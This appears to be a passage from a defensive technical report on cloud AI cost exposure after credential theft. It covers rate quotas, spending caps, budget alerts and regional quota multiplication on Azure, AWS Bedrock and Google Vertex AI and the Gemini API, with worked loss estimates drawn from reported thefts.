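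Anthropic has usually priced output at five times input. For Claude models with a rate of 10 or 15, output therefore uses up the quota faster than it adds to the bill, so a day of pure input would cost the most. On this endpoint, defenders can estimate the maximum bill for Claude from the input price, but the output price is safer for models whose quota counts every token once. The bill can exceed the estimate if a model reads a lot of text from Bedrock's cache, because AWS charges a reduced price for each read but does not count it against the quota.

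#### Lower quotas for new accounts

New accounts often get much less than the published defaults. *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026) describes a customer whose quota in March 2026 was zero for every Anthropic model, although the default for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 5 million TPM. Even a two-word prompt failed. An AWS employee replied that quotas stop customers from "accidentally running up a huge bill". Microsoft discourages using quotas in a similar way. AWS's support staff told the customer to build up more account history first.

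In *Can't access any model on Bedrock*, an AWS moderator said that reduced or missing quotas are expected for new accounts and those with little AWS history. AWS reviews these accounts before it restores the quotas. The moderator was correcting some people on the forum who had mistaken zero quotas for a technical fault.

A quota of zero is the strongest default that any of the three platforms applies to a new account, since it stops even someone with an administrator's credential from running up model charges. It also causes trouble for honest customers. Ziva, a customer that published a timeline of its dispute with AWS in May 2026, had a limit 1,000 to 2,000 times below the default. AWS wanted to see more use before raising it, but the low limit prevented that use. When Ziva asked for 47,000 tokens per minute, the request tool rejected the request because the figure was below the default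 of 2.5 million.

Older accounts may have higher quotas. Koo reports in *Ultra Low Bedrock LLM Rate Limits for New AWS Accounts?* that new accounts can have limits as low as two requests per minute, and suggests that developers use their old, inactive accounts instead. If he is right, a forgotten account is more useful to a thief than a new one. The retailer has paid its bills for years, so its account may well have full default quotas for models that nobody there has ever called.

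Quotas can also fall. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history, fraudulent usage and regional factors among the reasons AWS may change an account's defaults.

#### Requests for an increase

To get more capacity on bedrock-runtime, a customer uses the AWS console to request an increase in a model's cross-region quota. Support staff then offer to raise the single-region and daily quotas too. AWS asks for the model, the region, a short explanation of the use and a forecast of normal and peak traffic. Like Microsoft, AWS gives priority to customers who already use the quota they have, so a thief in an idle account would have a weak case for an increase. The request would also give AWS a reason to look at the account.

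#### Separate quotas on bedrock-mantle

AWS meters the newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, separately from the older one, even for the same model. Someone whose credential works on both endpoints can use both quotas, so the exposure calculation has to include both. On bedrock-mantle, AWS sets separate quotas for input and output and doesn't limit requests per minute. The maximum cost per minute on that endpoint is the input quota times the input price, plus the output quota times the output price.

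Some models on this endpoint have no published account quota. AWS's *Scaling and throughput best practices* warns that AWS's capacity still limits their throughput, which leaves an owner with the same problem as Gemini on Vertex AI. Customers have been able to see the quotas that do exist in the usual AWS console since May 2026, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* announced the change. Customers request increases through a support form, and AWS approves an increase only if existing use justifies it.

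### When theft looks like growth

A system that raises quotas automatically with use needs a way to distinguish a customer's growth from a thief's traffic. Microsoft's published criteria include no check that the customer made the requests. If a thief kept a GPT-5 deployment at its limit for long enough, Azure might move the subscription from Tier 1 to Tier 2 and triple its exposure for that model. Microsoft describes automatic upgrades but no automatic downgrades, so an owner should check the tier after dealing with a theft.

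On Vertex AI, a thief's charges count toward the organisation's spending, which determines its usage tier. Suppose a company normally spends $100 in 30 days and a thief adds $2,000 of Gemini use. The company moves from Tier 1 to Tier 3, and its threshold for Pro models rises from 500,000 to 2 million tokens per minute. The thief could already exceed the old threshold, so the main effect is that the thief's requests are less likely to be displaced by other traffic at busy times, until the charges drop out of the 30-day total.

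AWS is less exposed to this problem because someone must ask for an increase and give reasons. But heavy use of the existing quota counts in a customer's favour, and a thief's traffic could account for that use.

Nobody appears to have published a case in which stolen use raised a rate quota. Many known thefts lasted only hours, which is probably too short to trigger an increase based on usage trends. A slower theft, such as the one METR did not notice for weeks, would be more likely to raise a quota, but METR's report does not describe this happening. Victims may also never check whether their quota changed. The risk is plausible enough to justify opting out of automatic increases on Azure where use is steady, but it deserves less attention than dollar caps that rise automatically.

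### How a thief can block the owner's service

A thief's requests count against the same quota as the owner's, so the thief can use up the quota and block the owner's requests, as Brucato warned in 2024. That harm remains even if the provider later cancels the bill.

Azure counts failed requests toward a deployment's limit, so once the deployment reaches that limit, the owner's program may use up more of it by resending them. Under heavy traffic, Azure can also lower a deployment's effective limit for a few hours to protect other customers, so the owner could still be short of capacity after the stolen key is revoked.

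Heavy use can cause delays in more of a company's subscriptions than it causes refusals. For each model, Microsoft publishes a monthly volume beyond which replies may take more than twice as long, counting use across all of the company's subscriptions. A thief who used GPT-4o at 1 million tokens per minute around the clock would reach its volume of 12 billion tokens in a little over eight days, and could slow programs in subscriptions the thief never entered.

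On Bedrock, a thief uses the same quota as every program in the account that calls the same model on the same endpoint in the same region. If the output quota on bedrock-mantle runs out during a reply, AWS ends the reply there, so the owner's users may see incomplete answers. The single daily quota for all models limits the bill, but a thief who exhausts it with one model would block the others for the rest of the day.

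On Vertex AI, the whole organisation shares a threshold, so a thief with access to an old test project can use it up. The company's main product may then lose its priority when demand is high. Its requests would be among the first that Google Cloud held back, though they would not necessarily fail.

Incident reports mention bills much more often than outages, so the size of this harm is hard to judge. A customer's report, *Claude Opus 4.7 quota suddenly changed to 0 TPM in Bedrock*, gives some idea of it, although no theft is known to have occurred. The customer's existing account lost its quota in May 2026, and its service stopped working. AWS's support staff could not promise to restore access and recommended Claude Opus 4.6, for which the account still had 3 million TPM. A victim of theft could also switch models if its programs allow it, because Bedrock's per-minute quotas are separate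 for each model. But AWS may also cut an account's quotas because of fraudulent use, and the victim would then lose capacity first to the thief and again to the cut.

On Bedrock, error codes help defenders find out why requests are failing. A 429 throttling error generally means that the account has reached a quota or that AWS has limited its rate, while a 503 or 529 means that AWS is short of capacity. On Vertex AI, a 429 means only that demand for a shared resource is high, so an owner has to check the organisation's token use to see whether a thief is adding to it.

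Separating programs limits the damage a stolen key can do. On Azure, a company can put its main product and its experiments in different resources, each with its own key and its own share of the quota. A thief with the key to the experiments can't use up the product's share. On Bedrock, the equivalent is a separate account for each important program.

### Setting a quota near real need

Azure gives owners the most direct control, because they choose how much of the subscription's quota each deployment gets. The right limit for a deployment depends on its traffic in the busiest minute and on how Azure counts tokens. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 40 requests in its busiest minute, each with a 1,500-token prompt and a maximum reply of 500 tokens. Azure counts 2,000 tokens per request, or 80,000 in that minute, so a limit of 100,000 TPM leaves some room.

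With GPT-6.2 Sol and an even split of input and output, that limit allows up to $864 of spending a day, compared with $8,640 at 1 million TPM. The quota a chatbot needs depends on its reply limit as much as its traffic. If the program allowed replies of up to 4,000 tokens, Azure would count 5,500 per request, and the same 40 requests would need 220,000 TPM. Lowering the reply limit to what the chatbot needs is an easy way to reduce exposure, because the chatbot can then run on a lower quota.

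The drawback appears when traffic exceeds the forecast. If a sale brings 70 requests a minute, Azure serves 50 and refuses 20. If the rush lasts a minute or two, programs that wait before retrying will get most of their answers a little late. If it lasts an hour, the chatbot fails to answer 1,200 requests, more than a quarter of the total. Requests that arrive in bursts can fail before reaching the per-minute limit, because Azure also checks the request rate over periods of 1 to 10 seconds. A deployment with a limit of 600 requests per minute may refuse the eleventh request in a single second.

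A shop can probably accept its chatbot occasionally refusing a request in return for cutting exposure by 90%. A company that sells the model's answers may prefer a limit of two or three times its normal peak. Either can raise a deployment's limit before a busy day if the subscription has quota left, and Microsoft says to allow 15 minutes for the change to take effect. Until the limit is raised, someone with a stolen resource key can't use the remaining quota.

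Customers have less control over quotas on Bedrock and Vertex AI. The error Ziva received suggests that Bedrock customers can't use AWS's request tool to set a quota below the default. AWS recommends that customers limit tokens in their own programs, which prevents accidental overuse but doesn't stop a thief who calls Bedrock directly. On Vertex AI, customers can't make the Gemini threshold a hard limit, but Google Cloud generally lets them lower fixed quotas, such as those for Claude.

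## Budget alerts and spending caps

An owner needs a spending cap as well as a rate quota to limit the total bill. Until 2026 most customers had only budget alerts, which leave the service running. Google's *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era* (McMullin and Gupta, 2026) acknowledged that traditional cost tools usually warn managers without enforcing a cap. Many large companies had therefore built their own cut-offs, some as crude as detaching the payment method from the account.

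### Why an alert does not limit the loss

An alert depends on billing data, which arrives late because the provider must first collect usage records from many services and apply the customer's prices, discounts and credits. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs usually appear within a day but can take longer. In the tyre-shop case, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* reports a wait of ten hours, by which time the two-hour attack had ended.

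The owner then has to see the message, find the cause and shut off the access:

> Loss before the theft stops = spending per minute × (minutes until the alert + minutes until the owner acts + minutes until the shutdown takes effect)

Suppose an attacker spends about $200 a minute, the rate in the first hour of the tyre-shop attack. If an alert arrives after two hours, the owner deletes the key 15 minutes later, and the key works for another 23 minutes, the loss is about $31,600. A lower alert threshold would hardly help. In zanbezi's case, spending averaged about €69 a minute, so it would have crossed a €10 threshold only about a minute before it crossed €80.

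Even an owner who sees the alert at once can lose thousands of dollars while looking for the cause. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, The Register, 2026) describes the case of Rod Danan, who runs a job interview preparation company and whose Google bill had never passed $50 a month. In March 2026 he received an email about a $3,000 charge, and Google charged him another $5,000 in the five minutes he spent searching for the source. By the time he shut off the API, the total was $10,138, almost all of it for generating videos and images.

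Alerts are more useful against slow thefts. METR's stolen key cost about $29,000 a day for three weeks, so an alert that arrived a day late could still have prevented most of the $600,000 in charges if someone had acted on it. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced Google Cloud alerts that compare early signs of a project's daily AI spending with its usual pattern, without waiting for the final figures. These alerts should shorten the first delay in the formula, but someone still has to respond.

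### Caps on the Gemini API

One of the largest reported thefts from a small customer happened a month before Google announced caps for the Gemini API. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that someone compromised a Mexican software company's key on 11 or 12 February 2026 and ran up $82,314.44 in charges in about two days. The company usually spent $180 a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, one of the company's developers wrote on Reddit that the bill would bankrupt it if Google insisted on payment. As of early March, Google had not reduced the bill.

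*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) describes two kinds of spending cap that Google introduced on 16 March. The project cap is an optional monthly limit that the customer chooses, and it stays in place until someone changes it. Google sets the account cap according to the customer's usage tier. The account cap applies automatically, but it rises as the customer moves up the tiers.

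Google's *Billing* gives the payment history needed for each tier. The table's last column shows another limit, which Google applies only to some accounts.

| Tier | Payment history required | Monthly account cap | Spending allowed in any ten minutes, where this limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An active billing account linked to the project | $250 | $10 |
| 2 | $100 paid, and three days since the first payment | $2,000 | $200 |
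| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 |

The account cap covers every project linked to the same billing account. When their combined Gemini API spending reaches the cap, Google pauses the API in all of them until the first day of the next month. A thief who runs up charges in a forgotten test project can therefore shut down the company's main product if that product uses the Gemini API.

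#### Old customers start with high caps

Payments for any Google Cloud service count toward the tiers, so a company can qualify for Tier 3 without ever using Gemini. The tyre shop had been paying about $44 a month since 2020 and would have passed $1,000 in total after about two years. Its loss of about $14,000 was below the lowest Tier 3 cap, so if Google had placed the shop in that tier, the account cap would not have stopped the attack.

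The Mexican company would have reached $1,000 after six months at its usual rate. Under the new rules, a Tier 3 cap of $20,000 would have prevented about three-quarters of its loss, and a $100,000 cap would have prevented none of it. A $500 project cap would have worked far better, because the customer can set it close to normal spending and Google does not raise it automatically.

#### Prepaid credit

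Since 23 March 2026, new Gemini API customers have generally had to pay in advance. The minimum purchase is $10 and the maximum is $5,000. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on that billing account stops working for the Gemini API. The balance can go slightly below zero because of processing delays, and Google deducts the difference from the next purchase.

A new customer with $10 of prepaid credit has a much tighter limit than the $250 account cap. But Google recommends turning on automatic reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. With that on, a thief can keep spending the owner's money until another limit applies. Prepaid credit also doesn't cover Vertex AI, which Google bills separately.

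Customers who reach Tier 3 may switch from prepaid credit to paying after use, but Google doesn't let them switch the billing account back. Companies that pay by invoice can't use prepaid credit or the Gemini API's own spending caps.

#### What a ten-minute delay can cost

Google says project caps can take about ten minutes to stop spending, and customers must pay for anything spent in the meantime. The table shows what that delay would cost at the average spending rates in four reported thefts.

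| Theft | Spending per minute | Spending in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican software company | $29 | $290 |
| zanbezi's project | €69 | €690 |
| Tyre shop, first hour | About $200 | About $2,000 |
| Jet Night's victim, if the whole bill built up within eight hours | About $2,000 | About $20,000 |

With a $500 project cap, the Mexican company would have lost about $790 instead of $82,314. At the highest rate, spending under the same cap would reach about $20,500, nearly all of it during the delay. That rate is an upper estimate, and most small accounts' quotas probably wouldn't allow it, so for a small business the delay is a minor weakness in an otherwise effective control. Large customers have more reason to combine the cap with a low rate quota. Batch jobs and long agent sessions may also exceed a project cap.

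The spending limit per ten minutes reduces this overrun. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026) records that Google added the limit to its documentation on 23 June, about two weeks after the attack on the tyre shop. At $200 per ten minutes, a two-hour attack like that one would cost about $2,400. A thief would need almost 17 hours to reach a $20,000 account cap, which gives the owner a reasonable chance to notice.

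Google says only that the limit depends on an account's billing history and standing, so customers can't tell from the published rules whether it applies to them. Defenders should leave it out of an exposure calculation unless they can confirm it does.

### Caps that rose during an attack

A thief's spending can trigger automatic upgrades that raise the victim's spending cap. Suppose a company made its first payment to Google two months ago and has paid $60 in total, which puts it in Tier 1. A thief runs up $250, and Google charges the company's card. The company has now paid $310, enough for Tier 2 and a cap of $2,000. Once the thief reaches that cap and Google charges the card again, the company qualifies for Tier 3. Upgrades usually take effect within ten minutes of a payment.

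Google says it may occasionally refuse an upgrade after a review, but its published criteria don't exclude payments caused by a sudden burst of use. In the tyre-shop attack, Google charged the card four times in 31 minutes. A customer with no previous payments would be safer, because the waiting periods of 3 and 30 days would keep the cap low during a short attack.

Isuru Fonseka, another customer who spoke to The Register, received a bill of about $17,000 on a tier that should have stopped at $250. According to Johnson, Google explained that a cap can rise automatically to $100,000 once the account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. The ten-minute delay is unlikely to explain the bill, because the thief would have had to spend about $1,700 a minute.

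Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, used a separate key for each project, separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. He was still billed A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400) after more than 60,000 requests overnight. The charges exceeded both his A$10 budget and a spending cap of about US$1,400.

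Index.vn describes the A$10 budget he set in April 2026 as an alert, so it could not have stopped the charges. The failure of the larger cap is more serious because charges continued for about US$17,000 beyond it. This again suggests an automatic increase more than a short delay.

The attacker also didn't need to steal Davies's key. According to Tech and Business' *Google Cloud Customer Hit With $18,000 Bill After API Key Attack*, Davies had published an app from AI Studio months earlier and forgotten about it. Someone found the app's public address and sent requests to it, and Google's software added the key to each request. Restricting the key to Gemini would not have helped, because the app was using the key to call Gemini. A low project cap would have limited the loss whether the attacker had the key or only the address.

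Automatic upgrades exist partly because low caps interrupt honest customers. *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working* is a customer's complaint that a live product stopped at the $250 cap even though the account had spent nearly $2,000 in total and should have qualified for a higher tier. Another customer, in *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, had used $226.97 by 20 April and paid $41.30 early to reach Tier 2. The billing page showed the new $2,000 cap, but requests kept failing. A button that let customers raise the cap themselves would have served both these customers and victims of theft better.

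#### Refunds

Google at first refused Danan a refund, saying it had found no evidence of fraud. It reimbursed both Danan and Fonseka after The Register published their stories, but kept automatic upgrades.

Two refunds that followed press coverage are a poor guide to what other victims can expect. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, a customer with a Maps key from 2018 describes waiting more than two months while support staff repeatedly asked for another five to seven business days. Nobody has published figures on how many victims get their money back. A company setting a cap should assume that it will have to pay any charges the cap doesn't block.

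### Google Cloud spend caps

The Gemini API's caps do not limit spending on Vertex AI, so a project with a low Gemini API cap could still run up a large bill there. Google Cloud's "spend caps" cover both. Google began a private preview of them on 22 April 2026 and a public preview on 28 July. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported in November that they had become generally available.

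Spend caps are still optional. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month, and caps are available only for the Gemini API, Vertex AI and two services that run customers' own programs, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Google included Maps in the private preview but not in the later list. A company would need 60 caps to cover the Gemini API and Vertex AI across 30 projects. The new programming interface makes that practical, but a project created afterwards has no cap until someone adds one.

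Google Cloud speeds up enforcement by using estimated costs at list price, before discounts or credits. For a customer with a large discount, the cap can therefore stop usage before the actual bill reaches it. Nambi says a cap acts within minutes for AI services. Requests already in progress can finish, and the customer pays for any overrun, so Google Cloud advises setting the cap slightly below the most the customer is willing to spend.

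#### Charges that continue

A spend cap pauses new use of a service, but it doesn't delete anything or end fixed commitments. Reserved capacity keeps costing the same, and machines that are already running can keep adding charges. On Vertex AI, a thief with enough permissions can rent machines to run a model, so responders still have to look for such machines after the cap takes effect. They should also check whether the cap counts charges for Claude and other third-party models, because Google Cloud's list of covered services includes only the platform as a whole.

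Customers who buy Google Cloud through a reseller cannot use spend caps. They have to ask the reseller what limits it offers, and rely on permissions and quotas in the meantime.

#### Lifting a cap

An administrator can lift a cap before the end of the month, and Google Cloud then restores the service within about an hour. The cap does not apply again until the next month unless someone raises its amount. For example, a thief using a stolen credential might push a company to its $1,000 cap on the tenth. If the administrator assumes the traffic is genuine and lifts the cap, the thief can spend without a cap for the remaining three weeks. Raising the amount to $1,500 immediately after lifting the cap would restore a limit.

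Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its spend caps, so the company has to create them again.

During the public preview, a block stayed in place until someone lifted it. Google Cloud now lifts every block automatically on the first of the month. This is convenient for a company that has used up its budget, but a thief who still has a working credential can start spending the new month's budget. Responders who find a block should therefore look for the cause before the month ends, even if nobody at the company needs the service.

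A monthly cap also protects less at the start of the month than at the end. If a company normally spends $100 a day and sets a cap of $3,500, a thief could spend almost all of it on the first day but only about $600 on the thirtieth. A daily cap of $200 would be much tighter, but Google Cloud doesn't offer one.

### Spending limits on AWS

Most AWS customers still have no hard cap on their total bill. On 16 September 2026, AWS announced monthly spend limits as part of its new sign-up process. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, welcomed the feature and hoped that AWS would soon extend it to existing accounts, but until it does, the retailer cannot use it.

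Customers who have the feature must set the limit themselves, for up to ten projects. AWS sends notices at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, then pauses the whole project when spending reaches it, which is a broader response than Google Cloud's. If a thief uses models in a project that also runs a website, reaching the limit takes the website down too. The owner has to raise the limit to reactivate the project. If nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

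AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay in a month and refers to usage beyond it that "was not charged". This suggests that AWS may bear the cost of an overrun, whereas Google bills the customer. But AWS counts that usage when it calculates the lowest new limit a customer can set after a pause, so an owner should check whether AWS will charge for it before reactivating the project.

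The minimum limit is $20 or AWS's estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is higher. High activity in the previous month also raises the minimum. For another month after an expensive theft, AWS might therefore reject a limit near the owner's normal spending.

AWS offers optional controls that act before spending reaches the limit, but they are poorly suited to model theft. One pauses the most expensive resources about four days before AWS expects spending to reach the limit, but that forecast is too slow to catch an attack that lasts a few hours. For Bedrock, this control deletes reserved capacity, and AWS's description of it doesn't mention ordinary pay-as-you-go calls.

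#### Automatic actions on a budget

On older accounts, a customer can connect a budget to an automatic action, such as a policy that denies further use, so that no person has to respond first. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, a guide from the consultancy Convective dated 4 December 2026, recommends this but compares AWS Budgets to a smoke alarm, because the data behind it updates at most three times a day. The automatic action still has to wait for that data. At Sysdig's 2024 estimate of $46,080 a day, a thief could spend $15,360 in the eight hours between two evenly spaced updates.

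AWS also publishes a free add-on that sends an email at 80% of a budget and takes automatic action at 90%. It supported only virtual machines in September 2024 and later added some databases and other services. Services it doesn't support continue to incur charges.

#### Dollar limits on model calls

AWS introduced Bedrock Gateway on 1 December 2026. In *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*, the Chinese version of the announcement, AWS says that companies can give each user and group a dollar budget and enforce it before requests reach the model. EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026) adds that administrators can also use the gateway to manage access to models. The budgets largely replace the per-user caps that AWS customers previously had to build themselves.

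A gateway can limit only the requests that pass through it. If a stolen credential also has permission to call Bedrock directly, a company should assume the budget doesn't apply to those calls and deny them with a separate policy. The gateway doesn't protect the retailer by default, because somebody has to set it up first and nobody there uses Bedrock.

By August 2026, AWS had also added cost controls for Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running AI agents. These controls may not stop a thief who calls a model without using AgentCore.

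### Spending limits on Azure

Azure has had a hard spending limit for years, but only on subscriptions that run on credit, such as free trials. The limit equals the credit and is on by default. When the credit runs out, Azure disables the subscription's services unless the owner has removed the limit. Pay-as-you-go subscriptions, the ones that can produce a large bill, don't have this limit. Their budgets can send alerts and trigger automation the customer has written, but the budgets rely on billing data that arrives late.

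Foundry's cost controls are the nearest equivalent to Google's caps for model calls. Foundry checks each request as it arrives, so the overrun should consist mainly of requests already in progress. If 100 requests costing two dollars each were running at once, the overrun would be $200, while a ten-minute delay could allow $20,000 at the highest reported rate.

Customers who use these controls should set the budget in dollars if their main concern is the bill. A budget of 100 million tokens, split evenly between input and output, would allow $600 of use on GPT-6.2 Sol but $2,400 on GPT-6.2 Astra. A short reset period also reduces the amount a thief can use at any one time. The subscription's owner should also check whether a control would cover resources that a thief adds later.

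### Who can raise or remove each cap

The Gemini API's account cap is the only one in the table that applies to paying customers by default and the only one that rises without a customer request.

| Control | Default | What it covers | Delay | Who can raise or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API account cap | On | All Gemini API use on one billing account | Probably about ten minutes | Google, automatically or on request |
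| Gemini API project cap | Off | Gemini API use in one project | About ten minutes | The project's owners, editors and administrators |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Off | One of four services in one project | Minutes | Anyone with the spend-cap permissions for the project or billing account |
| AWS spend limit | Off; limited release | Everything in one AWS project | Not published | The project's owner |
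| Bedrock Gateway budget | Off | Users and groups whose requests pass through the gateway | Checked before a request reaches the model | The gateway's administrators |
| Foundry cost control | Off; preview | Model calls under the control | Checked on each request | Anyone who can change the control |

A thief with a stolen key that can only call models can't change the customer's own caps, but one with an administrator's or billing manager's identity may be able to. Google's account cap would still apply, but at Tier 3 it may be too high to protect a small business.

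Companies can reduce this risk by giving the permission to change caps to very few people and to no programs. On Google Cloud, they need to check projects as well as the billing account, because someone can have permission to change a project's spend cap without any rights over the billing account. The broad Editor role deserves particular attention because it is enough to change a Gemini API project cap. Google Cloud's list of budgets also marks lifted caps as "Lifted", and one that nobody at the company remembers lifting is a reason to investigate.

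## Regions as a limit and as a multiplier

A region can reduce exposure, because nobody can call a model in a region where the provider doesn't offer it. TimeWell (2026), a Japanese consultancy, counted only seven models at Vertex AI's Tokyo endpoint in September, so a credential that worked only there would give a thief few models to use. But regions can multiply exposure too, because a thief may be able to use the separate quotas of several regions at once. Few customers restrict regions unless they have a reason to, so for most of them regions increase exposure more than they reduce it.

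### Azure's regional quotas

Azure's regional quotas apply even to Global Standard deployments. A request counts against the quota of the region where the customer created the resource, wherever the model runs. Microsoft tells customers they can get more total quota for a model by spreading deployments across regions.

A Tier 1 subscription has a quota of 1 million tokens per minute for GPT-5.4 on Global Standard. At GPT-4o's list prices, with tokens split evenly between input and output, a quota of that size allows $9,000 of spending a day in one region and $90,000 in ten.

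A thief with a single resource key can't multiply the quota this way, because the resource belongs to one region. The thief needs an identity that can create a resource and a deployment in each additional region, such as one with the Contributor role. The subscription must also have unassigned quota in those regions. If the owner has only used one region, any quota in the other nine is still unassigned.

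Some subscriptions have a quota of zero for some models in some regions. In *Question about Azure OpenAI quota in Canada Central/East*, Centaur MD (2026) reports a quota of zero in Canada Central for most chat models, including GPT-5.4, but 400,000 TPM for each of two transcription models. A Microsoft moderator replied that the customer could not deploy the models with zero quota there until Microsoft approved a quota request, and that Microsoft might refuse if the region was short of capacity. Owners should therefore add up the quotas shown for each region in the Foundry portal rather than multiply one region's quota by the number of regions.

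Microsoft has begun to remove the multiplier. Under a change dated 7 May 2026, it counts quota for two speech models, Realtime Translate and Realtime Whisper, across the whole subscription, and it describes them as the start of a wider change. If Microsoft treated GPT-5.4 the same way and left the quota at 1 million TPM, the exposure in ten regions would fall from $90,000 a day to $9,000. Owners should check which rule applies to each model, especially those released since May.

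#### Closing regions on Azure

A company can use Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for organisation-level policies, to allow AI resources only in named regions. The policy takes effect when someone creates or changes a resource, so existing resources in a blocked region generally keep working until someone deletes them. The main drawback is that developers have fewer other regions to use when their usual one is full or doesn't offer the model they need.

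Microsoft's "instant access" feature, now in preview, lets customers call supported models by name without creating a deployment. This could weaken policies that check new deployments, such as the example Microsoft publishes for restricting models, because there would be no deployment to check. Instant access might also let a resource key reach models that the resource's owner never deployed, so owners should check whether it works on their resources.

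### Bedrock's regional quotas

A thief has less to do on Bedrock, because using a new region doesn't require creating anything there. Permission to call a model covers every region unless the company has limited it. At the default quota of 5 million TPM, a thief can spend $21,600 a day on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one region. Across four regions, the number Sysdig assumed in 2024, that comes to $86,400 a day, nearly twice Sysdig's estimate. Bedrock's daily quota also applies to each region separately, so it doesn't limit the total across regions.

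AWS advises customers to spread requests across regions to avoid throttling. Calls from several regions are therefore weak evidence of theft in a busy account, though they would be strong evidence in the retailer's account.

#### Subscriptions and opt-in regions

A Marketplace subscription made in one region makes the model available in every other region that offers it. According to AWS, this holds even if a policy forbids the caller to subscribe in those other regions. If a company allows subscriptions only in Ireland, a caller could still use those models in Oregon. To prevent this, the company has to deny calls to the models in Oregon.

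Opt-in regions give somewhat more protection, because someone must first switch the region on and, for Claude on the older endpoint, submit Anthropic's form again. A thief with an administrator's identity could do both, but a thief whose key can only call models could do neither.

### Cross-region and global inference on Bedrock

Bedrock can also send a request from the region that received it, the source region, to a different one. The customer calls an "inference profile", which specifies a model and a set of regions, and Bedrock chooses a destination region from the set to run the model.

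A geographic profile keeps requests within an area such as the US or the EU. For example, a call from Northern Virginia to the US profile for Claude Sonnet 4.5 can run there, in Ohio or in Oregon (AWS, *Geographic cross-Region inference*). A global profile can use any commercial region. AWS introduced global profiles in September 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*). Customers can now call them from more than 20 source regions, and they cost about 10% less than geographic profiles, according to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*.

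An inference profile's destinations can include opt-in regions that the customer never switched on, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*. Routing requests there doesn't add to the bill, because AWS sets the price by the source region.

#### How AWS counts the quotas

AWS lists separate quotas for calls that stay in one region, calls through geographic profiles and calls through global profiles. If each quota were 1 million TPM for a model, someone calling from a single source region might be able to use 3 million. The newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, has its own quotas in addition to these.

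The global quota is the hardest to add up because it is unclear whether 20 source regions share one quota or each have their own. AWS calls it "a global limit" but tells customers to view and raise it in the source region. A cautious owner would count it once for each source region until AWS confirms that the regions share it.

#### Rules that deny unused regions

Many companies use an organisation-level policy to block the AWS regions they don't need. Cross-region inference complicates such rules because AWS checks more than the source region. For a geographic profile, the request fails if the policy blocks any possible destination region. For a global profile, AWS checks the source region, then checks again with the region name set to "unspecified".

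A rule that denies everything outside an approved list of regions therefore blocks global inference, because "unspecified" is not on the list. Denying particular regions by name does not block it, even though the two rules seem equivalent. The table compares four rules for a company that wants to use only Northern Virginia.

| Rule | Direct call in Oregon | US profile called from Northern Virginia | Global profile called from Northern Virginia |
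|---|---|---|---|
| Deny every region except Northern Virginia | Blocked | Fails, because Ohio and Oregon are blocked | Blocked |
| Deny Oregon and other unused regions by name | Blocked | Fails, because at least one destination is blocked | Works, and may run in Oregon |
| Deny unused regions for every service except Bedrock | Works | Works | Works |
| Deny every region except Northern Virginia, but exempt routing through approved profiles | Blocked | Works if the exemption includes the profile | Works if the exemption includes the profile |

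The failures in the third column can surprise developers who think they are using an approved region. Classmethod's *If you're using Bedrock in a Control Tower environment* describes a case in which a policy blocked a call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Bedrock had routed it to Ohio.

One of AWS's suggested fixes is an example of the third rule, which exempts Bedrock from the regional block. This gets the developers working again, but it also restores a thief's access to the separate quotas in every region the company had closed. The fourth rule limits exposure better. It ties the exemption to an inference profile, and AWS confirms that this doesn't lift the restriction on the original call, so callers still have to start from an approved region.

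A company that doesn't need global inference can deny calls to global profiles. AWS recommends an explicit denial because it still applies if someone later grants the permissions for those calls by accident. Companies that set their regional rules through Control Tower, AWS's tool for governing many accounts, should make the change there, since AWS strongly discourages editing Control Tower's policies by hand.

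Closing regions also makes monitoring easier. Bedrock records global calls in the source region's logs, wherever the model runs, so a company with one approved source region has only one set of these logs to watch.

### Regional, multi-region and global endpoints on Vertex AI

Vertex AI offers three kinds of endpoint, and the caller chooses one by using its network address. Google Cloud gave Claude a global endpoint with a separate quota in July 2025 (Yao and Pareek, 2025, *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic's Claude on Vertex AI*). In April 2026 it added multi-region endpoints, which cover the whole US or EU (Lyall and Li, 2026, *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI*).

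| Endpoint | Where the model runs | Claude quota | Gemini capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | In the region's country or wider jurisdiction | One for each region | No usage tier; least spare capacity |
| Multi-region | Anywhere in the US, or anywhere in the EU | One for each of the two areas | No usage tier; separate from global capacity |
| Global | Anywhere | One global quota | Usage tier sets a threshold that traffic can exceed |

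For Claude, the quotas add up much as they do on Bedrock. Suppose a project has 1 million TPM on the global endpoint, on each of the two multi-region endpoints and in each of three regions. Someone with permission to call Claude in that project could use 6 million TPM without creating anything.

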